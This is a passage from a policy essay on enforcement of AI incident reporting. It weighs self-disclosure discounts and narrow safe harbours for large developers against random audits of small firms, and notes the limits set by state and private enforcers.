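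The self-disclosure policy may also favour large firms. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy with 551 violators that did not, and found that large companies were more likely to use it. A small firm without a compliance department may not notice its own violations, so it can't disclose them. If it is later caught and pays the full penalty while a large firm pays a tenth, its owner will see favouritism, even though the same discount was open to both.

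Forgiving every violation would be a mistake. Many American states passed laws protecting companies that audited themselves, and Guerrero and Innes compared the results across industries from 1989 to 2003. Limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, but sweeping immunity raised it, because companies that expected no punishment had less reason to prevent violations. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends piloting safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. Guerrero and Innes's results suggest that these safe harbours should be narrow.

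So the regulator should investigate the large developer, make it repair the damage and compensate the victim, and reduce only the punitive part of the penalty. The discount should shrink if the victim had already discovered the intrusion, as Hugging Face had before OpenAI came forward, and disappear if the developer lied about its safeguards. Officials could tell the small firms that the same terms apply to them, and offer a reporting form they can complete without a lawyer.

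The rest of the staff's time should go on the silent firms, even though none of them looks as important. Many will have broken no rule by saying nothing, because the frontier laws don't cover them, but officials can still test whether their products work as advertised. Suppose officials draw 50 of the 2,000 firms by lot and find violations at 10. The number of firms with violations among all 2,000 is then probably between about 220 and 660, a crude but useful estimate. First offenders with minor violations would get a warning and a second visit, and only those that ignored the warning would pay a fine. A 2.5 per cent chance of a visit won't deter firms much, but the large developer would no longer be the only company officials have looked at, and no small firm could say the regulator picked it for being weak.

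The plan has a weakness that the regulator can't fix alone. A discount from the FTC would not bind state attorneys general, who could quote a laboratory's incident report in their own complaints. Private plaintiffs could use the report too. Additional enforcers can make up for one another's favouritism, but they also make it harder for any one of them to promise that a laboratory will fare better by reporting an incident than by staying silent.
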